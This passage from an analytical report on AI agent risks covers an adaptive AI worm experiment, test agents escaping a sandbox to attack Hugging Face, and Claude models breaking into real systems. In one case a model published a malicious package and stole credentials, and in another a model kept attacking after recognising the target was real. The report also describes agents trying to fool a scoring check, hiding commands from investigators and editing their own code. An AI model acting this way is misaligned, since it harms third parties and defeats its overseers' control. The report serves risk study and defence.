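It could also use flaws that were not in its model's training data. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and gave the agent access to the published descriptions. The agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited flaws whose patches had been available for weeks or months. An adaptive worm could start using a flaw within days of its announcement, when far fewer people have installed the patch.

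The worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target, which took time, and it needed about five days to reach half the network. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so extra copies didn't produce the accelerating spread of Code Red or Slammer. This may be partly because the network had only 33 machines, which allowed just five doublings and left the worm with mostly difficult targets by the end.

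A real outbreak could spread faster or slower than the one in the test. To save on equipment, Guan and colleagues ran the model for all copies on a shared pool of chips, so the main runs didn't test whether the worm could set up its own model. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. They note that a real worm starting with one capable machine might have spread more slowly while its copies waited for answers. The test network also had no antivirus software or active firewalls, every machine had at least one known weakness, and each could reach all the others. But faster chips and better models would shorten the five days.

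Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw will no longer stop a worm of this kind. This is right, but defenders have other options. Dividing a network into sections that can't freely reach one another limits how far any worm can spread, however it breaks in. Owners can also use similar agents to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. Five days also gives defenders much more time to respond than Slammer's ten minutes did, provided someone is monitoring the network.

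A future worm could be both fast and adaptive. It could use a fixed attack on all the easily infected machines within minutes and use an AI model only on the few where that attack fails. Both methods exist, but nobody has reported testing them together.

### Where the comparisons break down

The historical record includes only the worms that people noticed. Slammer was easy to notice because it never stopped searching for machines to infect. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. An agent with the goal of lasting would have good reason to spread slowly, so slow spread would not mean that it was harmless.

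Earlier worms also couldn't adapt to defenders. WannaCry's kill switch worked because every copy contained the same check and none could remove it. Guan and colleagues saw their agent change its own code several times after failed attempts, so they kept the experiment's safeguards outside the machines it could reach. A built-in off switch would be much less dependable in an agent that can edit its own program.

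Many computers now install patches automatically, which would have kept Slammer from spreading widely. But far more devices are connected to the internet than in 2003, and some never receive a patch. It isn't obvious which change matters more.

The comparison with disease doesn't hold for immunity. A person who recovers from an infection usually has some protection, but a computer cleaned of malware is as vulnerable as before until someone fixes the weakness. However, a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, faster than any health service can vaccinate people.

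Nuclear weapons differ from AI mainly in what governments can control. Uranium plants are large and hard to hide, so inspectors can check them under a treaty. A model's weights fit on a portable drive, and anyone can copy an open-weight model without leaving a trace of where it went. The chips that run large models are easier to count than copies of the weights, so they are the closer equivalent of uranium.

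Road safety improved because almost everyone involved wanted fewer crashes and learned from each one. An attacker would also learn from failures. The history of cars is therefore a fair guide to accidents with robots that people are trying to make safe, but a poor guide to deliberate harm or to a flaw that takes effect in every machine on the same day.

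## What deployed AI agents and robots have done

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI had started the agents to test how well its models could hack, and hadn't meant them to reach the internet. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without permission. The agents stole login details and private files, but nobody has reported any physical harm. Robots and drones have killed many people, but mostly without using AI.

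### How a test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks seem to be impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, with no internet access. But the agents could all fetch software from the same internal store, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there. It created one with a request for help as its name. Other agents saw the name and replied by creating their own folders.

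*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out a formula for every flag. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read a record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this nonexistent check when they could have submitted the flags.

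Some of the agents searched Hugging Face for clues about the scoring program. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose its own files, and by the afternoon the agents could run commands there. They ran code on 41 servers in all, and went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. More than 90% of the agents that were already regular users of the message board joined in.

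### Who started the agents

The 700 attackers were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI's researchers launched for the test, starting on 7 July. They were therefore instances rather than replicas made by other agents, and neither report's account of the attack describes an agent copying its weights or setting up a working copy of itself. About 95% of the attackers ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

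Some details of the attack resemble self-replication but were not. Hugging Face's first statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, mentioned "self-migrating command-and-control", which refers to the attackers' channel for sending orders, not to the model. The agents also installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that collected new orders every five seconds, but it was a short script with no language model in it. The agent that started the message board passed its research to a successor, which then directed hundreds of other agents, but OpenAI had started the successor separately, with the same task and a larger budget.

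The group did grow by recruiting AI systems that were already running, which is another route on Crawley and Tanaka's list. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, a doubling about every half hour. Three hours later, only 76 had. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched new batches. Recruitment could never make the group larger than the number of agents OpenAI was running, but it let one agent with an impossible task draw on the work of hundreds.

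This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's assumption that copies of a model would cooperate on a large scale. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing the test so the others could learn how the scoring worked. But OpenAI had trained the research model for teamwork, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. So we can't infer that they would cooperate against people in general.

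The attack mostly ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed these agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same test and decided they didn't need to stop it. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could shut the model down because the weights were on its own computers. It reported that the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, but later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

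### A malicious package on 15 systems

The attack prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

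In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the staff of a fictional company to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. Claude stole login details from that system and used them to get further into the company's network.

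The package contained no language model, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of the 15 systems passed it on, so its reproduction number was apparently zero. Anthropic also states that Claude didn't copy itself out of the test in any of the three incidents. But the case shows how far one instance can reach without replicating. The instance had no knowledge of the security company, and it got in because the company's scanner installed new packages automatically.

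Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company's systems were real but carried on. The second, an unreleased model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That fairly explains how the models got online, but is less convincing as an account of why Opus 4.7 continued after noticing the mistake.

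### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

By the end of October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a language model had copied itself from machine to machine outside an experiment. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October, Michael Bailey, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, still described such models as "in the future". Even in Anthropic's October experiments with household devices, the model that completed the whole process ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each device rather than copying itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

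Some real malware has some of the features of self-replicating AI. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that tried to copy itself onto shared drives and prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. The program did not copy the model, which stayed on Google's servers, where Google could cut off access.

METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but couldn't make them robust against shutdown (summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, 2026).

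*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) forecast much more than this by now. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In this version, somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people send out copies with some cryptocurrency and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 "rogue" instances are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027. Most of them earn money, a fifth carry out cyberwarfare for states, and 3% have destructive goals.

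Ånestrand's prediction of self-replication in the laboratory was roughly right, as Palisade's experiments of May 2026 show, but there is no public sign of the wave predicted to follow. Likely obstacles are a lack of suitable machines, money to rent them, and people who want to try. At the rental prices Palisade found, 100,000 copies would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million a day. Copying speed doesn't explain the wave's absence, because growing from one instance to 100,000 in five months requires doubling about every nine days, and Palisade's model took less than an hour per copy.

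Undetected cases could change this comparison, but probably not by enough to make the forecast correct. If each rogue instance had only a one in 10,000 chance of being publicly exposed by November, we would expect about ten exposures from 100,000 instances, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. With 100 instances, the chance of none would be 99%. The public record is therefore strong evidence against a population of 100,000, but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

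This calculation treats each exposure as independent, which may be wrong. If every instance used the same disguise, they might all stay hidden. An agent that rents a server and does odd jobs for money can look like an ordinary customer, and investigators may mistake an AI break-in for a human one. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in. Anthropic found out because it kept records of everything the models did, but nobody keeps such records for an open-weight model on a rented server.

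Ånestrand counts an agent as rogue if it operates beyond anyone's control, even if a person launched it and it still follows that person's instructions. Somebody could therefore add 1,000 agents to his total by starting them by hand, without any of them copying itself. As with the Hugging Face attack, researchers would need to check who started each instance before treating a large count as evidence of self-replication.

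### Deaths from factory robots

Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. In 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and a robot's arm hit him from behind. Most later deaths also involved machines that repeated a fixed movement while somebody was in the way.

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year, compared with about 5,000 workplace deaths a year from all causes. In 78% of the robot cases, the machine struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Over four-fifths involved robots fixed in one place, so a fence and a reliable off switch might have prevented many of the deaths.

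These deaths are weak evidence about robots controlled by language models. Few of the machines could have chosen a different action, and none could leave its workstation to follow somebody. The number is also low partly because people have been kept away from robots for decades. Deaths may be more common with humanoids that are meant to work next to people.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better guide, because AI controls how they move and they share the road with people who haven't agreed to take part. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking to avoid erratic stops, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

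Driverless cars on the road today do much better. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it has published its methods and much of its data. 127 million miles is also too few to measure the effect on deaths with much confidence. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about one and a half deaths over that distance even if Waymo's cars were no safer than average.

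Cars in the same fleet can also fail together. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked the traffic. The cars could cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that it was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Hundreds of stopped cars are more dangerous than one because they can hold up fire engines during an emergency.

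### Drones in war

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of physical force used at a distance on a large scale. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and by early 2025 its officials attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024.

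People fly most of these short-range drones. The pilot watches the drone's camera view through goggles, picks a target and steers the drone into it. Many long-range drones have no pilot, but they fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, so they don't need AI to pick a target either. The deaths therefore mainly show what cheap flying machines can do under human direction, and only a small share could be evidence about AI.

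AI mostly helps drones in the last few hundred metres of flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Some drones carry a small image-recognition program that keeps steering towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures come from people in the Ukrainian programme, not from a controlled trial. She also found that Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year.

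Drones that choose their own targets are much harder to document. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops. The panel said these drones could attack without a connection to an operator, but it didn't establish that they were doing so at the time, or that they killed anyone that way.

The need for pilots still limits how many drones can attack at once. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones at parked bombers from lorries that had been driven close to air bases deep inside Russia. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. An AI system that could replace the pilots would remove one limit on the size of such an attack. Somebody would still have to build the drones and get them within range, though people can transport them without knowing about the attack, as Ukraine's lorry drivers reportedly did.

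### What incident reports miss

All these records leave out cases that nobody noticed or chose to report. Near misses with factory robots rarely reach a national database, and armies don't publish reliable lists of the soldiers they have lost to drones. Records of hacking are probably even less complete, since a victim may never find out about a break-in, let alone learn whether an AI agent was behind it.

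Even a complete count of accidents can't give an accident rate without a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. American regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not the distance the cars have driven, so a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one. Nobody counts the hours that people spend near factory robots. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents in its test. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then about 1% to 6% of them used the message board. That difference matters a lot for predicting how often agents will do this again.

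Companies also have reasons to play down their own accidents. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report. It also had to correct the software in all 950 of its cars, because any of them might have done the same.

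The two reports on the Hugging Face attack give different motives for it. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since they already had the flags. The second account seems more reliable because it draws on the agents' own reasoning from about 1,300 runs. But Wijk and colleagues worked within dates that OpenAI had set, couldn't run the main model, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. Agents had also successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the records, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

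METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents routinely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would look at whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also need the developer's records, so it would work for an agent on a company's servers but not for replicas that had already left those servers.
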